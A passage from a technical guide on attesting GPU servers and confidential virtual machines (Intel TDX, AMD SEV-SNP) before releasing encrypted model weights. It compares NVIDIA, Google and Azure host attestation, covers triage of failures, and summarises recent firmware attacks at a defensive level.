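5. If it finds one, it issues the certificates that scout needs for nearly all further communication. Otherwise it withholds them, and scout tries again every minute for the next ten years.

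An administrator can turn the latest report into a bundle, or allow a single automatic approval for one machine or profile. Because the profile includes the BIOS version, a firmware update creates a new profile with no bundles. The updated hosts fail attestation until somebody approves the first of them, and that approval is a good time to read the log.

The same approval can also be permanent and cover every machine, a setting NVIDIA describes as "accept anything". The controller makes a new bundle from any report that does not match an existing one, so it enforces no PCR values, and a host with altered firmware gets its own bundle. An operator who uses the setting to bring up a new site should remove it before the first tenant arrives, then review the bundles the controller created.

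The check shows that the host booted the expected inspection image, but it doesn't cover the operating system that the tenant starts afterwards. The provider can use the result to find UEFI changes that a previous tenant left behind. A model owner would need a separate quote from the system that runs the model.

### Google's signed policy for each machine

Google's design, as the company described it in May 2024, sets reference values from each machine's intended state rather than from what the machine first reported.

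1. Google's management software keeps a record of the parts in each machine and the software assigned to it, and updates the record after repairs.
2. From this it generates a policy for that one machine. For every root of trust, the policy lists the root certificate, the unique hardware identity, the firmware version, the expected measurements and the physical location.
3. It signs the policy and stores it on the machine.
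4. Before assigning work, the job scheduler fetches the policy, checks its signature, sends a nonce to every root of trust and compares the answers.
5. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials that its jobs need to use other services.

Each machine has one expected state, so the scheduler doesn't have to choose among 360 combinations. Instead, the management software must track every repair and update. This is practical for a company that controls its whole fleet, but much harder for one that rents servers from several providers.

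When the policy is stored on the machine it describes, an intruder can't edit it without invalidating the signature, but could replace it with an older signed policy that allowed vulnerable firmware, much as in the openSUSE attack. Google gives each policy a serial number and revokes the old one when the intended state changes. Schedulers keep a local copy of the revocation list, so they can check a machine without contacting a central database, and jobs can still start if that database is down.

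### Azure's Host Attestation Service

Microsoft runs a Host Attestation Service in a restricted environment in every Azure cluster. Microsoft's undated *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a policy that consists mostly of rules about the boot log.

1. The host sends the service a statement of its configuration, based on its boot log.
2. The service checks that Secure Boot is active, that db and dbx have the right digests, and that only trusted parties hold the KEK and PK.
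3. It also checks that debugging was off at boot, and that a code integrity policy limits which drivers and other privileged programs can run.
4. If the host passes, the service issues credentials sealed to that host and to specific PCR values.
5. If it fails, Azure blocks communication with the host and opens an incident.

Sealing the credentials protects them after they leave the service. An intruder who copies them to another machine can't open them there, and the original host can't either if it boots different measured software. A host that fails attestation goes back into use only after a detailed investigation of the cause.

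| | NVIDIA Infra Controller | Google | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the expected state | First reports from each profile | Planned hardware and software | A policy that defines a secure host |
| Evidence | The host's TPM | Every root of trust in the machine | The host's TPM and boot log |
| Withheld after a failure | Certificates for the controller | Jobs, user data and credentials | Credentials and all communication |
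| Next step | Retry until an administrator acts | Automatic reinstallation | Investigation |

A small operator can start with NVIDIA's method, as long as someone reads the first log, and then add records of each machine's TPM and GPUs as Google does. In every case, the check works because the host can't get something it needs without passing. If the verifier only sends an email, a host that fails can still receive model weights.

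### Triage of a failed attestation

Google reports that most of its failures come from bugs in software rollouts, although some may be malicious. Its systems try to reinstall a failed machine automatically. If failures rise during a rollout, the systems stop it and alert the engineers, who roll it back or release a fix.

Automatic reinstallation makes sense when most failures are accidents, but it can destroy evidence on the disk and normally leaves firmware changes in place. Azure's practice of investigating first is safer but slower. A reasonable compromise is to reinstall automatically only when the unknown entries come from the operating system and match a current rollout. A person should review any failure that involves firmware, Secure Boot or identity.

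1. **Keep the host out of service.** It should receive no new keys, data or jobs. If it is running a job, the operator should stop renewing its credentials.
2. **Save the evidence.** This means the quote, nonce, logs and GPU reports, along with the policy version that the verifier used. A restart clears the PCRs.
3. **Find the check that failed.** A missing report, a bad signature and an unknown hash have different causes.
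4. **Count the affected hosts.** The operator should see whether they share a model, a rack, a recent update or a technician's visit.
5. **Trace each unknown hash.** The build records, the maker's manifest or a reference host may contain it.

The table lists common failures, with the harmless explanation to check first.

| What failed | Harmless explanation | What suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
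| No report arrived | The host did not boot the right image, or its attestation program crashed | The host is otherwise working normally |
| Endorsement certificate | Nobody has installed the TPM maker's certificate | The TPM differs from the one on record |
| Nonce or signature | The request timed out | The quote matches an older one |
| Log replay | A firmware bug, a full log or a missing systemd log | Identical hosts replay correctly |
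| PCR 0 or 2 | A firmware update or a new card | No maintenance took place |
| PCR 4, 9 or 11 | A kernel or bootloader update | The hash is not in any build record |
| PCR 7 | A certificate or revocation update | Secure Boot is off or db has an unknown key |
| GPU identity | A technician replaced the GPU | No repair record exists |

In NVIDIA's controller, the state `WaitingForMeasurements` means that scout has sent nothing, while `MeasurementsCAValidationFailed` means that the TPM maker's certificate is missing. NVIDIA usually shows a download link for the certificate, but a person has to install it and should confirm that the link leads to the real manufacturer. For `PendingBundle`, which means that no golden values match, the controller can find the closest bundle so that the operator can focus on the registers that differ. If the log itself is wrong, recovering the missing measurement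 may require an investigation like mjg59's, though comparing the host with an identical one is much quicker.

Suppose an operator sends a new UKI to 50 of its 400 hosts, and 12 of them fail attestation with the same unknown hash in PCR 11. The build record shows that the hash belongs to a variant of the UKI for one hardware model, and that nobody added it to the policy. The operator stops the rollout, adds the value through the normal approval process and checks the 12 hosts again. On the same day, a host outside the rollout fails with an unknown bootloader in PCR 4. That host was not due for any change, so the operator should isolate it and examine its disk.

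Failures with a shared cause can still be the result of an attack, since an intruder who controlled the update system could change many hosts at once. The build record is better evidence of whether a failure is harmless than the number of failures, provided it is stored on a system the intruder could not reach.

The most dangerous shortcut is to approve a failed host's current values to stop the alarm. NVIDIA's controller can do this with one command, and an administrator with customers waiting for GPUs has a strong reason to use it. The operator should require an explanation for every changed entry before anyone can approve a report.

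If nobody can explain the change, the operator should rewrite the firmware from the maker's package, preferably without relying on the host or its BMC, because reinstalling the operating system is not enough. If PCR 0 still differs from a reference host's, the operator should replace the board. Any keys the host has held since its last good quote may have been stolen, so the operator should revoke them and tell the owners of any model weights or data that were on the machine.

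## Confidential virtual machines and what their tenants can check

A customer who rents GPUs usually can't run the checks that Google and Azure run on their own hosts, because the provider controls the host's TPM, event log and hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines). An ordinary hypervisor can also read and change all of a virtual machine's memory, so a tenant who distrusts the host can't rely on a record made inside the virtual machine either.

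A confidential virtual machine addresses both problems. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and signs a report of what the machine started with. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging).

### Moving the root of trust into the CPU

On an ordinary host, the server maker's firmware makes most of the early measurements and the TPM signs them. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU maker's hardware and firmware make and sign these measurements.

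On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor creates each virtual machine's encryption key, measures its starting memory and signs its reports. It also sets up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The CPU checks this table so that the hypervisor can't swap pages or restore old ones unnoticed. On Intel servers, Intel software called the TDX module manages the protected virtual machines from a special CPU mode. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists the module, its loaders and the CPU hardware as the trusted parts, each with its own security version number.

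The host's UEFI firmware, option ROMs, bootloader and kernel are outside this trusted set. If the design works, an intruder who takes over the host through a flaw like the one in the PXE driver can stop the tenant's virtual machine but can't read its data.

AMD derives the signing key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware versions, much as DICE does, so a chip running old firmware should not be able to sign as if it ran the new version. A TDX machine gets its signature from a quoting enclave, a small protected program on the host that relies on SGX, an older Intel technology. Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so verifiers will presumably have to support a different signer.

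### What the launch measurement covers

The launch measurement is a hash of the memory that the CPU maker's firmware loads before the virtual machine runs. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how the Secure Processor builds it up one page at a time. In simplified form:

`new digest = SHA-384(old digest || SHA-384(page) || address || page type || permissions)`

As with a PCR, the result depends on both the contents and their order. It also covers the starting state of each virtual CPU, so a tenant who changes the number of CPUs has to calculate a new reference value. TDX keeps its launch measurement in a register called MRTD.

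By default, the loaded memory contains little more than the guest's own UEFI firmware. The guest is the virtual machine, as opposed to the host. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that such a measurement tells the tenant nothing about the operating system or root filesystem. On SEV-SNP, measured direct boot can extend it:

1. QEMU hashes the kernel, initial RAM disk and kernel command line.
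2. It writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware image.
3. The Secure Processor measures the firmware, including the table.
4. As the guest starts, its firmware hashes each component and compares it with the table.

If the kernel command line contains a dm-verity root hash, this 48-byte measurement covers the whole read-only system. To predict it, the tenant needs builds that produce identical bytes every time, because even a different timestamp in one file would change the measurement.

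The verifier must also check the report's debug setting, because the host can read the memory of a virtual machine that allows debugging, even if its launch measurement is correct.

### Continuing the record inside the guest

TDX has four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) for software that loads after launch. They start at zero, and the guest can only extend them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) matches them with PCRs as follows.

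| TDX register | Contents | Comparable PCRs |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Guest firmware | 0 |
| RTMR 0 | Guest firmware's data and settings | 1 and 7 |
| RTMR 1 | Kernel, initial RAM disk and boot parameters | 2 to 5 |
| RTMR 2 | Applications and other software outside the kernel | 8 to 15 |
| RTMR 3 | Reserved | None |

The assignments vary in practice. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) also puts the initial RAM disk and boot parameters in RTMR 1, while Eisoldt and colleagues put them in RTMR 2. A tenant should therefore read the event log from a test boot before writing a policy.

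The guest's firmware makes the first RTMR entries, so tenants can trust them only if MRTD matches approved firmware. SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so its tenants have to include everything they want to check in the launch measurement or use a virtual TPM.

### Who runs the virtual TPM

A virtual TPM is a program that answers the same commands as a TPM chip. Anyone who controls its memory can set its PCRs to any value and copy its keys.

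If the hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, a malicious host can boot an altered kernel, fill the PCRs with approved values and sign a quote. The signature, nonce and log would all pass the tenant's checks. This kind of virtual TPM still helps a tenant who trusts the provider and worries about intruders inside the guest, but it can't prove that the provider left the guest unaltered.

SEV-SNP lets a virtual TPM run inside the encrypted machine instead. It divides the guest into four privilege levels, and a small service at the highest level can hide its memory from both the guest's kernel and the host. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes such a virtual TPM that saves nothing between boots, so the host has no stored keys to steal or roll back. However, a tenant can't seal a disk key to it and recover the key after a restart.

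| | Run by the hypervisor | Run inside protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Host can forge PCR values | Yes | Only by breaking the CPU's protection or the TPM's software |
| Guest kernel can forge them | No, unless it breaks into the host | No, if the TPM has a higher privilege level |
| Evidence about the TPM's own code | None in the CPU's report | Launch measurement |
| What the tenant has to trust | The provider's whole host | The CPU maker and the measured TPM software |

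Azure uses the protected kind. Its virtual TPM is part of a paravisor. *OpenHCL* (Oo) defines a paravisor as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level. According to Microsoft, the CPU's report covers the paravisor's measurement and the virtual TPM's public attestation key. The verifier checks this report, takes the key from it, and uses the key to check an ordinary TPM quote. A tutorial by Intel (2025) shows that the virtual TPM can also hold IMA's file measurements.

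The paravisor requests the CPU's report once, at boot, and keeps a copy. Eisoldt and colleagues object that the tenant can't put a new nonce into this report. One suggestion, in the Lib.rs documentation for a tool that reads these reports, is to put the nonce in the virtual TPM's quote. This shows that the virtual TPM answered recently, but the firmware versions in the CPU's report still date from boot.

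A measurement is also of limited use to a tenant who can't find out what it represents. Eisoldt and colleagues compared the main cloud services in March 2025.

| Service | Can the tenant reproduce the firmware's measurement? | Where the virtual TPM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, SEV-SNP | No, the firmware and paravisor were closed source | Inside the guest |
| AWS, SEV-SNP | Yes | Outside the guest |
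| Google, SEV-SNP | No, only compare it with Google's value | Probably outside |
| Google, TDX | No, only compare it with Google's value | Not assessed, since TDX has RTMRs |

AWS looks best in this table, but its launch measurement covered only the firmware, and a closed-source AWS tool modified the operating system image before launch. No service let the tenant verify everything without trusting the provider. The study did not examine GPUs, and at the time Azure's services did not yet use OpenHCL, Microsoft's open-source paravisor. A tenant should ask which paravisor a machine type uses and whether building its published source reproduces the measured value.

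### The host's PCRs beside the guest's measurements

| | Host's PCRs | Guest's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read them | The provider, and a tenant only if the provider shares a quote | The tenant |
| Who signs them | The host's TPM | The CPU, or a virtual TPM |
| What they show | The host's firmware, bootloader and kernel | The guest's firmware, and its later software if configured |
| What they leave out | Everything inside the guest | The host's UEFI firmware, BMC and hypervisor |

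A host can fail the provider's check while a tenant's virtual machine on it passes, or the reverse. Both results are correct because the two checks cover different software.

The tenant still relies on some of the host's firmware, and has to find its versions in the signed reports.

- **CPU microcode** helps enforce the separation between guest and hypervisor. AMD's report gives its version directly, while Intel's quote gives security version numbers.
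- **The Secure Processor's firmware or the TDX module** makes the measurements. AMD's report contains several version fields. Asad and colleagues advise setting a minimum for the reported version, which is the one that determined the signing key.
- **GPU firmware** handles the weights after decryption, and only the GPU's own report covers it.

The latest AMD report format also lists which fixes for known flaws were active when the guest launched and when it requested the report. This is more useful than a version number alone when a fix also needs a setting on the host.

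### From the reports to the key for the weights

Suppose a model owner rents a TDX virtual machine with eight B200 GPUs. The weights are encrypted, and the owner controls the key service that holds the decryption key. The owner has already stored the expected measurements and minimum versions in that service.

1. The virtual machine starts. The TDX module records its firmware in MRTD, and the guest's software extends the RTMRs.
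2. The GPU driver inside the guest agrees on a secret with each GPU over SPDM. From each secret, the two sides derive keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
3. A small program in the guest, the agent, opens a TLS connection to the key service and receives a nonce.
4. The agent requests a report from each GPU with that nonce, and confirms that each report belongs to a GPU with which the driver has a session.
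5. It requests a TDX quote and puts a hash of the nonce, the connection and the GPU reports in the 64-byte field for the guest's own data:

`SHA-512(nonce || TLS session value || GPU report 1 || … || GPU report 8)`

6. The key service checks the quote's signature, certificates, security versions and debug setting. It replays the event log to check the RTMRs, and recalculates the hash.
7. It checks all eight GPU reports, including that confidential mode is on.
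8. If everything passes, it sends the key over the same TLS connection. The agent decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the driver encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs.

A host's TPM quote can also include a hash of the GPU reports, but the provider could alter the software that calculates that hash. In a confidential VM, the CPU and guest measure that software, and the host can't change it in memory afterwards. The agent's check in step 4 therefore counts as evidence, provided the measurements cover the agent and the GPU driver.

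Intel warns that attesting the GPUs alone is not enough. The guest configures the GPUs and holds the data before it reaches them, so a compromised guest can leak the weights whatever the GPU reports contain. Intel's service can now check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The provider may also have a legitimate way into the guest. Many GPU clusters use Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, and its administrators can open a command line inside a running container. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that this can give the provider's administrator root access in a confidential virtual machine that has passed attestation. Their system adds a kernel module that measures the AI application itself. The key service releases secrets only to that application, and the guest's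 kernel blocks memory dumps. A tenant who doesn't need remote commands could more simply leave them out of the measured image.

Confidential mode reduces speed. Schambach and colleagues measured 35% to 63% lower throughput for a small language model on one H200, with the smallest loss at the largest batch size. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of only about 1% to 3% on B200s with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. It therefore makes sense to tune the software before rejecting confidential mode as too slow.

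### A kernel that Secure Boot did not check

CVE-2025-2296 shows why the key service should rely on measurements even if the guest uses Secure Boot. The flaw was in OVMF, EDK II's UEFI firmware for virtual machines.

QEMU can pass a kernel straight to OVMF without using a disk. Before version 10.0, QEMU filled in some fields at the start of the kernel file, which invalidated its signature. With Secure Boot on, OVMF tried to start the kernel normally and rejected it. OVMF then fell back to an older loading method that did not check signatures, so the kernel ran anyway.

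The flaw hardly matters for an ordinary virtual machine, since the host can already change anything in the guest. In a confidential virtual machine, the host could use it to start a kernel of its choice while Secure Boot was on. A verifier that checked only the firmware and the Secure Boot setting could then send the key to the host's kernel.

With measured direct boot, a substituted kernel has a different hash, which changes the table and therefore the launch measurement. The substituted kernel still runs, but the key service rejects it, so it never gets the weights. Running the wrong kernel before attestation does little harm because the guest holds no secrets yet.

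Since release edk2-stable202511, OVMF no longer uses the old method in confidential virtual machines. This change restores signature enforcement, but measurement is still needed because a host could supply an old, vulnerable kernel with a valid signature.

AMD's hardware can also enforce a measurement. The tenant signs an identity block containing the expected launch measurement, and the Secure Processor won't start a virtual machine whose measurement differs. The host could leave the block out, so the verifier has to check the report for the tenant's key digest. None of the SEV-SNP virtual machine services that Eisoldt and colleagues studied let tenants supply an identity block.

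### What recent attacks imply

The Mior attack is a reason for tenants not to ignore the host's UEFI firmware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that a modified BIOS redirects the Secure Processor's writes to a device such as a graphics card, which leaves part of the Reverse Map Table uninitialised. The researchers then gave a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a harmless one. In the walkthrough above, an AMD host could use this to obtain the model's key. The team tested one EPYC 9135 processor and considers two older generations potentially affected.

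In the Skyfall attack, a hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start and reads the data left in the CPU's cache. The attack forges nothing and changes no measured code, so the guest's attestation report would still pass. The researchers used it to recover a disk key, but they had altered the guest's kernel to pause at the right moment. *SKYFALL* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

AMD lists fixes for both attacks dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the full firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. A tenant can require the fixed versions in its policy, though this may exclude most of a provider's AMD hosts for a while.

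Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't protect tenants on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret used to derive the signing keys. Anyone who has this secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a cautious tenant should reject Milan processors.

Other attacks require physical access to the server. One uses the DDRop memory interposer, whose parts cost $159 according to De Meulemeester and colleagues. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models, so the tenant has to trust whoever controls access to the building.

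Rezabek and colleagues propose using the host's TPM to show where a confidential virtual machine is running. Their system links a TDX quote to a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, so that a verifier can tell the machine is in the provider's data centre and not in an attacker's office. They tested it on Google Cloud. The system protects the customers of a company that rents from a reputable cloud, but it does little for a tenant who distrusts the cloud provider, because the provider certifies the TPM.
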